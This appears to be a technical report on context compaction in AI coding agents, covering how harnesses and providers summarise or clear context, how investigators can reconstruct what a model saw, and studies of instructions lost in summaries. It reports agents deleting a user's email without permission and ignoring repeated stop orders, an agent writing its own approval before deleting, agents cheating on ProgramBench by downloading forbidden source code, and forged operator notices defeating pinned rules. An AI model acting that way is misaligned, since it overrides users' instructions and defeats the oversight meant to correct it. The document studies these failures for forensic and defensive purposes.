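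OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, keeps about 15,000 tokens of the most recent conversation alongside the summary, according to the current version of OpenCode's *Compaction*. It shortens long tool outputs in that recent part and replaces attachments with a short description. If the conversation is too long to summarise in one call, OpenCode sends the summariser a shortened text and may leave out the oldest exchanges, which can include the user's first instructions. In an experimental mode, OpenCode writes the summary at 85 percent of the threshold and swaps it in later, so the model's input does not change when the summary is written.

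Summarising can also change who appears to be speaking. In an example from Anthropic, a toolkit that runs compaction inside the operator's own program turns more than 50 exchanges into a single message in the model's role. In the July 2026 preview of OpenCode's *Compaction*, the model received the summary as historical context, explicitly not as new instructions. A user's order to delete nothing may therefore survive only as a remark about the past, and the model may give it less weight than a message from the user.

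*opencode compaction deep dive* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) extracted OpenCode's code as of March 2026. After an automatic compaction, OpenCode could add a message in the user's role that began "Continue if you have next steps, or stop and ask for clarification". Someone reading the log might make the opposite error and take this message for the user's permission to go ahead.

Compaction can happen before the context is full. Anthropic's toolkit adds up the token counts in each response, and after a web search that total can include text that Anthropic's server read several times. In Anthropic's example, the toolkit counts 334,400 tokens for a conversation that may hold only 63,000, and compacts far too early. If a tool call is pending when compaction starts, the toolkit removes the call before asking for the summary. Claude issues it again if it is still needed, so a log may contain the same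 call twice.

### OpenAI's encrypted compaction

An operator can instead have OpenAI's server compact the conversation by setting a token limit in the request. If the conversation crosses that limit, the server compacts it while producing the response, puts an encrypted compaction item in the output and continues from the shortened context. OpenAI calls the item "opaque". The model can therefore receive two contexts in one request, a long one before the item and a short one after it. If the harmful tool call comes after the item in the response, the model produced the call from the short context.

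In its next request, the harness can leave out everything before the latest compaction item, which OpenAI suggests as a way to reduce delays. The operator's copy of the old text then exists only in earlier requests or the session log.

A harness can also send the whole conversation to a separate compaction service and continue from the message list it returns. According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, this list contains all the user's messages followed by one compaction item. In its example, the user's request for a landing page for a dog petting cafe comes back in full, followed by an encrypted string. The response also gives the time of the compaction and the number of tokens used.

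An investigator can therefore read what the user asked for, but not what the model retained from web pages, files and its own earlier replies. If a web page had a planted instruction, the encrypted item might still contain it, but the operator could not find it by searching the request.

A third method is to put a compaction trigger at the end of an ordinary request. Unlike the automatic method, this one doesn't carry over tools that the operator added during the conversation, so the model loses them unless the harness supplies them again. An agent that stops using its approval tool halfway through a task may therefore no longer have it.

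The encrypted item works only with the same provider and model. If an OpenCode user switches models, OpenCode continues from the original conversation. The new model may then receive text that was no longer in the previous model's context, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what the previous model saw.

Anyone who holds the item can send it back to the same model and ask about it. OpenAI's sample code does this with a conversation about a trip to Kyoto, asking which city the trip is to. A correct answer suggests the item contains the city. For less obvious details, the method has the same weakness as asking a model to repeat its system prompt, because the model can give a plausible answer that the item doesn't support.

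### Anthropic's readable compaction

Anthropic's server returns its summary as ordinary text. AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud, describes two versions, both in beta.

In the version from January 2026, compaction starts by default when the input exceeds 150,000 tokens. The server writes a summary, puts it in a block at the start of the response and continues from there. On the next call, the harness sends its full history, including that response, and the server drops all the messages before the block. The request can therefore contain the whole conversation even though the model sees only the system prompt, the tools, the summary and what follows it.

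The API response lists the tokens for each pass only when a new compaction takes place. In AWS's example, the summarising pass read 180,000 tokens and wrote 3,500, and the pass that answered the user read 23,000. The main totals leave out the summarising pass, so a harness that saves only those totals loses the size of the context before and after compaction.

In the version from September 2026, the harness requests the summary separately and gets back a block with a cryptographic signature. The compaction takes effect only if a later request includes the block in place of the old messages, so a saved summary doesn't prove the model ever worked from it. The server rejects a block that doesn't match its signature, so if it accepted the block, the harness hadn't edited the summary, though the summary may still be wrong.

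The operator can replace Anthropic's summarising prompt in either version. The January default is an instruction to record anything helpful, including the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned. One replacement in AWS's documentation is an instruction to record code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A summary that follows that replacement could easily omit a user's request to wait for approval, and an investigator who doesn't have the prompt can't tell whether the operator's wording or the model's judgment caused the omission.

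### Clearing old tool results

OpenCode's first version cleared old tool results by a rule it called pruning. It went back through the results from newest to oldest and kept the most recent 40,000 tokens. If the older results totaled more than 20,000 tokens, it cleared them all, and otherwise it left them alone. It never cleared the output of the "skill" tool. It also kept the latest turn whole, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

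Suppose the migration agent has six tool results from earlier turns, and the first contains the company's rules on deleting data.

| Tool result, oldest first | Tokens | Total, counting back from the newest | What the model receives after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deletion rules | 6,000 | 63,000 | Placeholder |
| 2. Structure of the old database | 9,000 | 57,000 | Placeholder |
| 3. First migration log | 8,000 | 48,000 | Placeholder |
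| 4. Migration script | 12,000 | 40,000 | Full text |
| 5. List of customer records | 10,000 | 28,000 | Full text |
| 6. Second migration log | 18,000 | 18,000 | Full text |

Results 4 to 6 fill the 40,000-token allowance exactly. Results 1 to 3 total 23,000 tokens, which is above the minimum, so OpenCode clears all three. This cuts the tool results the model receives from 63,000 tokens to 40,000, plus three copies of the line "[Old tool result content cleared]". The tool names and arguments remain, so the context still shows that the agent opened the file of deletion rules, but it no longer contains the rules. The agent can open the file again.

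One turn earlier, only the first five results counted. They totaled 45,000 tokens, at most 6,000 of them over the allowance, so OpenCode cleared nothing. The model therefore still had the full deletion rules on that turn, but not on the next.

OpenCode kept the full text in its database and stamped each cleared result with the time. In March 2026, *fix(session): clear compacted tool output* (honeyspoon, 2026) proposed erasing the stored text too, since OpenCode no longer sent it to the model, but the proposal was closed without being merged. An investigator can therefore read the rules in the database and compare the stamp with the time of the deletion, though only for the first version of OpenCode. The July 2026 preview of the second version still accepted the pruning setting but ignored it, so a configuration file with pruning switched on doesn't show that any pruning took place.

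Anthropic's server clears tool results based on their number instead of their size. By default, it starts clearing when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. If the migration agent's six results were part of an input that long, the server would clear the same three. The harness would still send all six. A field called "applied_edits" in the response would give the type of edit and the amount cleared, here three results and about 23,000 tokens.

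The response field that reports clearing gives the number of cleared results but doesn't name them. The server clears the oldest first, so the count is often enough to identify them. The operator can exempt some tools or have the server clear the arguments of tool calls too, so the investigator also needs the settings in the request. Only the response to the harmful call shows what the server cleared for that call. When a harness streams a response, the field arrives near the end, and a harness that saves only the model's text will lose it.

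If the operator kept the request but not the response, Anthropic's token-counting service offers a partial check. It accepts the request with its clearing settings and returns the token counts before and after clearing, which are 70,000 and 25,000 in Anthropic's example.

The server can also clear the model's earlier reasoning. If the operator turns this on without setting how many turns to keep, the server keeps the reasoning from only the latest turn. If the operator also uses Anthropic's memory tool, which lets Claude keep notes in files, the provider automatically adds a warning to the context before a clearing so that Claude can save what it needs. Those notes may be the only record of a cleared result in later calls.

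OpenClaw, another open-source agent, waits to clear tool results until the provider's stored computation for the conversation has expired, which takes five minutes by default in the manual setting. It then shortens oversized tool results if the context is more than about 30 percent full, and if the context is still half full, it may replace them with a placeholder. After a break, the model may therefore no longer see text it had before. According to *session pruning*, a January 2026 copy of OpenClaw's documentation, these changes apply only to the request being sent. The stored conversation keeps the full text, so it isn't enough on its own to show what the model was missing.

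### Dropping the oldest messages

The simplest way to make room is to drop the oldest messages. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a tool that can do this in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. OpenAI's Assistants interface had one mode that kept a fixed number of recent messages and another that dropped messages from the middle until the rest fitted.

The model then receives a shorter conversation that looks complete unless the harness adds a note that something is missing. The session log may still contain every message. Semenov and Dorofeev point out in *Beyond Compaction* (2026) that this method ignores meaning. It can remove the tool call that defined a variable the agent is still using.

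One proposal has the agent mark each stretch of work as exploration or action, and state which exploration each action relied on. A fixed rule then removes finished actions first and never removes the user's messages. In one reported session, the agent completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy, but a single session is weak evidence that the method works in general. The fixed rule does help investigators, because anyone with the full history and the agent's marks can rerun it and get the same context.

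### What a summary can hold

Tirmazi and colleagues divide all these methods into selection and generation. Clearing and dropping are selection methods, so whatever remains is original text. An investigator who has the full history, the rule and its settings can usually work out what remained in the context. Summarising generates new text. Running the summariser again will probably give a different summary, so a saved copy is the only reliable evidence of the one the model received.

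Their main result limits how much a summary of a given length can preserve. The summariser has to finish before anyone knows what the agent will need next, and they show that this is the same as a known problem in communication theory. Alice holds the conversation and sends Bob a single message, which he must use on its own to answer a question Alice hasn't seen. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same. No summarising prompt can beat that limit. They also prove that for some questions, selecting original items needs more space than writing a summary, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

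Deployed summaries may fall well short of the limit. In a case study, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was in the set. The resulting error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing set membership, did much better at the same size. A control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. Prose is a bad format for long lists, so this is a harsh test, but agents do work with such lists. After compaction, a migration agent's context may still show that 312 records failed to copy without identifying them.

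### Repeated summaries and reports from sub-agents

When Codex, Claude Code or OpenCode compacts a second time, it works from a context that already contains the first summary, not from the stored original messages.

A user might tell the migration agent, "Ask me before you delete the old database." The first summary might keep this as "User wants to confirm deletion", the second might keep it as "Be careful with the old database", and the third might leave it out. The fourth summariser could not restore the instruction, because its input would no longer contain it. If each summary had a 95 percent chance of keeping an instruction, the instruction would have an 81 percent chance of surviving four compactions and a 15 percent chance of surviving 37. Real chances vary with the model and the instruction, but Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost more of a task's rules as compactions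 accumulated. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

Errors carry over in the same way. A summary might state that the tests passed when they never ran, and later summaries may repeat it. Semenov and Dorofeev note that nobody can detect such an error from the compacted context alone. An investigator therefore needs every summary in the chain to find where an instruction disappeared or a false statement first appeared.

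The report that a sub-agent returns to the main agent is also a summary. In a research design that Semenov and Dorofeev describe, the agent opens a separate branch for a sub-task and closes it with a message to the main thread. The main thread stays near 8,000 tokens while the agent processes more than 100,000 in all. A sub-agent working on a long task may also compact its own context, so its report can be based on a summary of what it read.

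### What investigators can recover

| Operation | Removed text | Replacement text | Moment of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by the harness | User or operator, if the harness keeps the full history | User or operator, if the harness stores the summary | User or operator, from a logged event or a stored marker |
| OpenAI's compaction | Operator, from earlier requests or the session log; OpenAI, if it stored the conversation | Only OpenAI, except for messages kept in readable form | Operator, from the response that contains the compaction item |
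| Anthropic's compaction | Operator, from earlier requests or the session log | Operator, from the response | Operator, from the first response or request that continues from the summary |
| Anthropic's clearing | Operator, from the request itself | A placeholder; the exact wording from Anthropic | Operator, from "applied_edits" in the response |
| OpenCode's pruning (first version) | User or operator, from the database | Anyone, since the placeholder is in the source code | User or operator, from the time stamp |
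| Dropping the oldest messages | User or operator, if the harness keeps the full history | Usually none | Operator, from recorded requests |
| Sub-agent's report | User or operator, if the harness keeps the sub-agent's record | User or operator, from the tool result in the main agent's log | The time of that tool result |

If nobody logged the change, it may still be detectable from the token counts. SyFI TraceLab counted a compaction when the input shrank by at least 64,000 tokens from one call to the next, had been at least 75 percent of the session's largest input before the drop, and did not return to 75 percent of its earlier size within the next three calls. The last condition excludes cases where the user briefly switched to another branch of the conversation. Of 2,750 large drops, 2,520 met all three conditions.

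The method misses drops of less than 64,000 tokens. The January version of Anthropic's compaction can start at 50,000 tokens, when the context is too small to shrink by that much. An investigator working on a single incident should look at every drop, then check the log and the provider's responses around the call where it occurred to find the cause.

### What a harness can save

Most of this uncertainty goes away if the harness saves the history before each compaction. Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, that run at set moments, including just before a compaction. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* gives an example script that copies the transcript at that point, and the hook can distinguish an automatic compaction from one the user requested. Codex also has hooks before and after compaction, according to *Codex CLI v0.129* (2026). Some harnesses save the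 history without a script, such as Cloudflare's toolkit for building agents, which summarises older messages for the model and keeps the full history in a database.

The saved history should be somewhere the agent doesn't use. Salle and colleagues tested a version of OpenCode that wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where it was. On a test of reproducing research papers, this made little difference to two newer models, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An operator who only wants evidence can save the file without telling the model about it. If the file is also outside the agent's reach, the agent can't delete it by mistake.

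The harness should also save the summary, the prompt that produced it and the name of the model that wrote it, since OpenCode and other harnesses let users choose a different model for summaries. In Claude Code, the hook that runs after compaction receives the text of the summary, according to *updated hooks*, a community copy of the documentation. *HOOKS README*, another community copy, lists a hook that receives the location of a sub-agent's own transcript when the sub-agent finishes. Anthropic could change these details in any release, so an operator should test that the scripts produce the files. With OpenAI's compaction, the operator can save only the encrypted item, so an operator that must be able to explain its agent's actions has good reason to choose a readable summary instead.

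Finally, the harness should log each change to the context as an event. The data that Codex passes to its hooks is a good model. An example in *Codex CLI v0.129* includes the session, the model, the time, whether the compaction was automatic, the number of turns so far (47) and the size of the context before and after (118,420 and 24,300 tokens). The event should also identify the first model call that used the new context. Clearing and dropping need events too, each listing the messages and tool results that the harness removed. When the provider edits the context, saving each response in full preserves the compaction items, the token counts and "applied_edits".

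## What summaries leave out: measurements and an inbox deletion

A log of every compaction shows when a summary replaced the conversation, but an investigator still has to check whether the summary kept the instruction that mattered. In 2026, several research groups measured how often summaries omit such instructions, partly because of an incident that February.

### The inbox deletion

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that the open-source agent OpenClaw had been deleting her email without permission. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. During the compaction, she wrote, the agent "lost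 my original instruction."

Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands that searched for old mail and deleted it in bulk. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", and by 6:03 she had told it to stop twice more. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

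The explanation that compaction removed her instruction is Yue's own, and the screenshots don't include the summary that could confirm it. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch said it could not verify what happened to the inbox, but suggested that the agent may have skipped her last prompt and gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. That would explain the deletions, which losing an instruction to wait does not. The order to delete must have come from somewhere else, such as an earlier instruction or a summary that turned "suggest" into "delete".

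When Yue later questioned the agent about her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. This reply is weak evidence against the explanation, because a question that mentions an instruction puts it back into the context. A model can then agree that it remembers the instruction whether or not it had the text an hour earlier.

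Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after 6:01, since Yue's orders to stop were new messages. Either the harness had not yet passed them to the model, or the model received them and continued anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that some readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but each of her messages contained other words. An investigator would need the summary, the request that led to the first deletion and the requests sent after 6:01 to settle both points.

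### A controlled version of the task

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation in which they could read the summary. They filled a test mailbox with 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens and gave an agent tools to list, read and delete them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They told it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". The deletion tool didn't require approval, so only this rule protected the emails.

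When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the researchers compacted it with OpenClaw's summarising prompt, which has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. The agent then resumed from the summary after a short message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted mail in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the rule was missing from the summary. In one session, the summary misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

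The rule survived in the summary in only 25 of the 100 sessions. In 47 of the other 75, the agent still deleted nothing. It deleted messages in 37 percent of sessions without the rule in the summary and 8 percent of sessions with it. These rates are less certain than they would be with 100 separate summaries, because the researchers produced only 20, of which five kept the rule, and continued each one five times with different wording.

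In a second set of sessions, the researchers used the same summaries but repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### Rules in long conversations

In their main test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The rules included "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric units. Another model then judged whether each summary still contained the rule. On average, 17 percent of the rules survived.

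The average combines very different results. It covers eight ways of compacting a conversation, two of which don't write a summary and kept almost none of the rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on longer conversations of 220,000 tokens, kept between 6.7 and 98 percent of them, depending on the prompt and the kind of conversation. Without its results, the average would be about 6 percent.

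Inserted rules might be easier to lose than rules that matter to the work, so the researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests). They then compacted the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. The best method kept 28.6 percent of the constraints. Even the method that keeps only the last five turns retained 17.5 percent, because some agents had repeated the constraint while they worked. An investigator checking whether a rule survived compaction should therefore search everything the model received afterward, including any recent messages the harness kept.

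The share of rules that survived compaction depended heavily on their position and the conversation's length. In conversations with many tool calls, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36 percent of rules from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message before compaction. Some compactors kept about 90 percent when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long. Marking rules as important raised the share kept by up to 14 percentage points.

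### Restoring a missing rule

These figures show that rules disappear, but not how much their absence matters. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each test gave the agent a rule, some ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the resulting tool call, for example by reading the recipient's address.

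Chen ran 1,323 such episodes with seven models, under conditions that included full context, compaction and planted text. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of episodes. The rate ranged from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the models never received the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47 percent of episodes.

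For five of the models, Chen had another model judge whether the summary had kept the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38 percent of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these episodes included planted text. The summaries that lost the rule might also have been worse in other ways, so Chen edited one by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the rule was removed from that summary, and in none when it was put back. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the failures, at least at that modest length.

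Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM-5.1 looked safe in the main test because its own summaries usually kept the rule. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rule in more than half of the runs. Chen concludes that the failure depends on the model writing the summary, not the model acting on it. But in the first row the acting model also seems to matter, since summaries by the same model led to violations in 93 percent of DeepSeek's runs and 33 percent of Claude's, although the margin of error is wide with 15 runs per cell.

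Where the rule appeared in the context also mattered. When Chen put it in a system message that the harness excluded from compaction, violations did not rise. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory and by 33 when it came from a tool. An operator's rule in the system prompt is therefore much safer than a user's request halfway through a session, such as Yue's.

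Violations rose by 50 points for a company's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for actions that models are trained to refuse, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A safety test that uses only the second kind of rule would miss most of the problem. Chen also found that an attacker can make such losses more likely by planting text in material the agent reads.

### Leading models on long tasks

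Salle and colleagues measured how much was lost when agents that worked for hours compacted their own contexts. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating, which forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original.

The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. By the tenth compaction, about two were missing. Averaged over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. A model counted the missing rules, and a person who checked 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with its counts. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a rule as kept when the person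 thought it was missing, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

The agents' scores changed much less. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well when compaction started at 160,000 tokens as when it started at 380,000, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lower setting and twice at the higher one. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, whose score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest setting.

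Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the kind of work the agents do. The agents save their code to disk, so after a compaction they can open the files and see what they have done. The rule against using the internet isn't in any file, so the agent can't recover it if the summary omits it.

They found the same pattern in 44 recorded sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and the summaries that followed kept 81 percent of them. The summaries lost 6.2 percent of the descriptions of a feature to build, 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 percent of the limits on what to change. "Wait until I tell you" is the kind of instruction that these summaries lost about six times as often as feature requests.

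### Why the loss rates differ

Taken together, the studies put the share of rules that survive a compaction anywhere from almost none to nearly all.

| Test | Conversation before compaction | Author of the summary | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inserted rules | 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini | Open models and GPT-5.4-mini | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 100,000 tokens | gpt-oss-120b | 25% |
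| Wang and colleagues, GitHub issues | About 104,000 tokens | Open models | 28.6% at best |
| Chen, summaries of different lengths | A few thousand tokens | Several commercial and open models | 88% with 300 words, 23% with 15 words |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | 160,000 tokens or more | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | About 69% at the first compaction |
| Salle and colleagues, recorded sessions | Varied | Models in Claude Code | 81% |

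Part of the gap comes from the studies' different choices of models. Wang and colleagues mostly used open models small enough to run on a single graphics card, while Salle and colleagues used leading commercial models from early 2026. Even among those, GPT-5.3-Codex lost about five times as many rules as Claude Opus 4.6.

The conversations also differed. To reach 100,000 tokens of ordinary chat, Wang and colleagues joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics and put the rule at the top. Retention was lowest in this setting, where a summariser could reasonably treat the rule as part of an old, finished exchange. In their recorded sessions, Salle and colleagues counted only constraints that still applied to the current task, which a summary is more likely to mention.

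The prompt's effect is less predictable. Anthropic's default prompt, unlike OpenClaw's, doesn't mention constraints. In long research tasks, GPT-5.4-mini kept 26 percent of rules with Anthropic's prompt and 98 percent with OpenClaw's. In the joined chats, it kept 28.3 percent with Anthropic's and 6.7 percent with OpenClaw's. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit to imitate operators who compact aggressively to save money, and the table shows how many rules are lost as a result.

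An investigator can't use these rates to determine what happened in a particular session. An agent that uses the same model as one of the studies may have a different prompt, a shorter conversation or a rule placed where it is less likely to be lost. None of the three studies tested OpenAI's separate compaction service, which returns the user's messages in full. The rates do show that losing a rule is common enough to check for whenever a compaction came before the harm.

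### What a missing rule proves

When an agent loses a rule in a compaction, the user may not notice, because the agent still has its goal and its files and can keep making steady progress. In Chen's tests, agents that had lost the rule still followed it in 62 percent of episodes, presumably by chance or out of general caution. An operator who reads summaries only after something goes wrong will find only a small share of the cases in which a rule disappeared.

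When a forbidden action follows a compaction, the missing rule may not have caused it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions without a reminder and in 13 with one. If the reminder worked as well as a rule in the summary would have, the missing rule accounts for 17 of the 30 deletions, and the others would probably have happened anyway. In Chen's tests, nearly every violation depended on the loss, because agents that had the rule never broke it. The likelihood that a missing rule caused a violation therefore depends on how reliably the particular model follows the rule when it has it, which an investigator can estimate by running the model again with the rule restored.

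The order of events is the easiest thing to check. Some agents in ProgramBench cheated, for example by downloading the original program's source code. Salle and colleagues found that the cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context, so losing the rules can't explain why it started. They add that an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may have little reason to repeat the rule in its summary. In that case, a reader who had only the summary and the outcome would think the missing rule led to the violation, when the violation led the agent to leave out the rule.

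Comparing the last request that contained Yue's instruction with the first command that deleted mail would help test her explanation. The explanation fails for any mail the agent deleted before the compaction. If the deletions began afterwards and the summary lacked the instruction, her explanation would be strong but not proven.

Agents may not follow a rule even if the summary keeps it. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, agents could write any reply or call any tool. They followed the rule 73 percent of the time when it was somewhere in the full conversation, 32 percent after compaction, and almost always when it came right after the summary. The 73 percent figure shows that a rule can become less effective in a long context even if nothing removes it.

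### Keeping rules apart from the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to keep every constraint. Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's prompt and tested it on the joined chats. Retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent with Alibaba's Qwen3, but the summaries still left out most of the constraints.

Keeping the rules in a separate list works much better than relying on the summary alone. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness appended to the summary at compaction. The list held 90 to 95 percent of the rules, and the agent chose the compliant answer in 93 to 96 percent of test questions, compared with about 54 percent with the summary alone. Processing a conversation of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds.

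Chen's version, called constraint pinning, puts the exact text of the rule back into the context after every compaction and checks that it is still there. It reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. To test whether agents became too cautious, Chen also gave three of the models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. With pinning, the models completed 99 percent of these, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in an uncompacted context.

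Both methods have gaps. The small model caught 88 percent of the rules about actions, the type that protects an inbox and the one it caught least often. It reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy that arrived in a file or a tool result. The harness also has to remove a rule when the user withdraws it, or the agent will keep asking for permission it already has. Chen's method needs a rule that someone can quote, so it doesn't cover expectations the user never wrote down. It also failed in 17 percent of runs when the recent conversation included a notice forged to look like an update from the operator. Labelling the pinned rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced this to 10 percent.

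A reminder also can't force a model to obey, as the 13 sessions with deletions show. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deletion, the harness can refuse to run the tool until the user has pressed a button, regardless of what the summary contains.

A separate list also gives investigators better evidence. If the harness saves it with each request, they can read which rules the model received on that call, even when the rest of the earlier conversation is in an encrypted item that only the provider can open.

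## Recording each request as the model received it

An operator can show which rules a model received on a particular call only if something recorded that call. The harness, the provider, or a gateway between them can make the record. Only the provider can record the context as the model received it. The harness and the gateway can record the request as sent and the response, which together reveal some of the changes the provider made to the request.

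### Three places to record

Most operators record inside the harness, which builds the request and so already has all of it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes each request to a file if the operator sets OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES to a folder. Each attempt gets its own record, including retries with changed settings. The file contains the full system prompt, messages and tool definitions, but Claude Code removes the model's extended reasoning from earlier turns. If the operator sends the requests straight to a monitoring service instead, Claude Code cuts each one at 60 KB by default, or about 15,000 tokens, which is a small part of a long session.

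A harness can also record material that it never sends, such as a command's full output before the harness shortens it. Recording inside the program works wherever the program sends its requests. PkgStats' *claude-otel*, a page about a tool built on this option, notes that Claude Code still writes the files when a user routes its requests through another service.

The harness misses model calls made by other programs. Claude Code doesn't pass its recording settings to the commands it runs, so if the agent runs a script that calls a model, the harness records the command and its output but not the script's request. Recording can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Rollout Trace* (2026) describes an optional tracing feature in Codex. A tracing failure must never make a session fail, so a session can end normally and leave an incomplete trace.

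A gateway is a server that copies each request and passes it on. A post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, describes a program that intercepts Claude Code's traffic this way. The program captured the system prompt, the tool definitions, the request settings and the separate call that writes a compaction summary, none of which the author found in Claude Code's session file. It also captured the headers, short labels sent with each request. An investigator needs these because a header can switch on a beta feature at the provider, such as one that edits the context.

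One gateway can serve several harnesses, and an agent that can change files on its own computer can't normally reach the gateway's records. But a harness set to a different address bypasses the gateway, as does a sub-agent that runs on another company's service. The operator can prevent some of this by blocking direct connections to the provider. If the gateway changes requests, for example by removing personal data, it should keep both versions. If a request contains only an identifier for a conversation that the provider stores, the gateway doesn't receive the conversation itself.

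The provider processes every request that reaches it, whatever the route. *Debugging Codex CLI Sessions with the OpenAI Traces Dashboard and OTLP Export* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers customers a dashboard of the model calls, tool calls and handoffs in a Codex session. A provider can't record what a web page contained before the harness shortened it, or calls to another provider's model.

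| Material | Harness | Gateway | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request as sent | Yes | Yes, if it takes that route | Yes |
| Text the provider adds or removes | Only what the response reports | Only what the response reports | Yes |
| Tool output before shortening | For tools the harness runs | No | For tools the provider runs |
| Sub-agents' requests | If the same harness runs them | If they take the same route | Yes, but perhaps without a link to the main agent |
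| Requests from scripts the agent runs | Usually not | If they take the same route | If they go to that provider |

An operator can match records from different places using the identifier that the provider returns with each response. Claude Code saves this identifier in both its session file and its exported logs. It also exports its own identifier, which covers requests that timed out before the server replied.

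Providers could make their part of the record easier to check without revealing their hidden instructions. With each response, a provider could return a hash of the received context combined with a secret random value, which would stop anyone from confirming a guess at the text by hashing it. If the provider later gave an investigator the text and the random value, the investigator could recompute the hash to check that the text was what the provider had originally hashed.

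### Storing requests or recomputing them

*Agent Incident Forensics* argues for storing every request as sent, because the history a model receives at a given turn often differs from the full transcript. It acknowledges that most teams log only the changes between requests because full requests are much larger.

The alternative is to store each user message, tool result, settings change or other event once, and to keep the code that turned these events into requests. To rebuild the request for call 150, an investigator runs that code on the events up to that point. According to *Codex CLI Session History* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex does something similar when a user resumes a session, loading the saved items from its session file.

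Recomputing a request requires a smaller record than storing it. It also lets the investigator follow the code to learn why an item was missing, whereas a stored request may contain only a placeholder. The result is exact if the code always produces the same output from the same input and the operator kept the right version of the code with all its inputs.

According to OpenAI, Codex takes its main instructions from a file named in the user's configuration, if there is one, and otherwise uses text that comes with the program for each model. An investigator who knew the program's version but not the user's configuration could rebuild the request with the wrong instructions. The rebuilt request could also be wrong if the investigator didn't know the date, the feature flags or the list of tools from an outside server.

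Recomputing an old request with newer code can add text that the model never received. Suppose an update raises the migration agent's limit on tool results from 10,000 to 12,000 tokens, so the harness keeps 300 lines at each end of the log instead of 250. A request recomputed with the new version would include a warning on line 280 that the original request left out, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the model ignored it.

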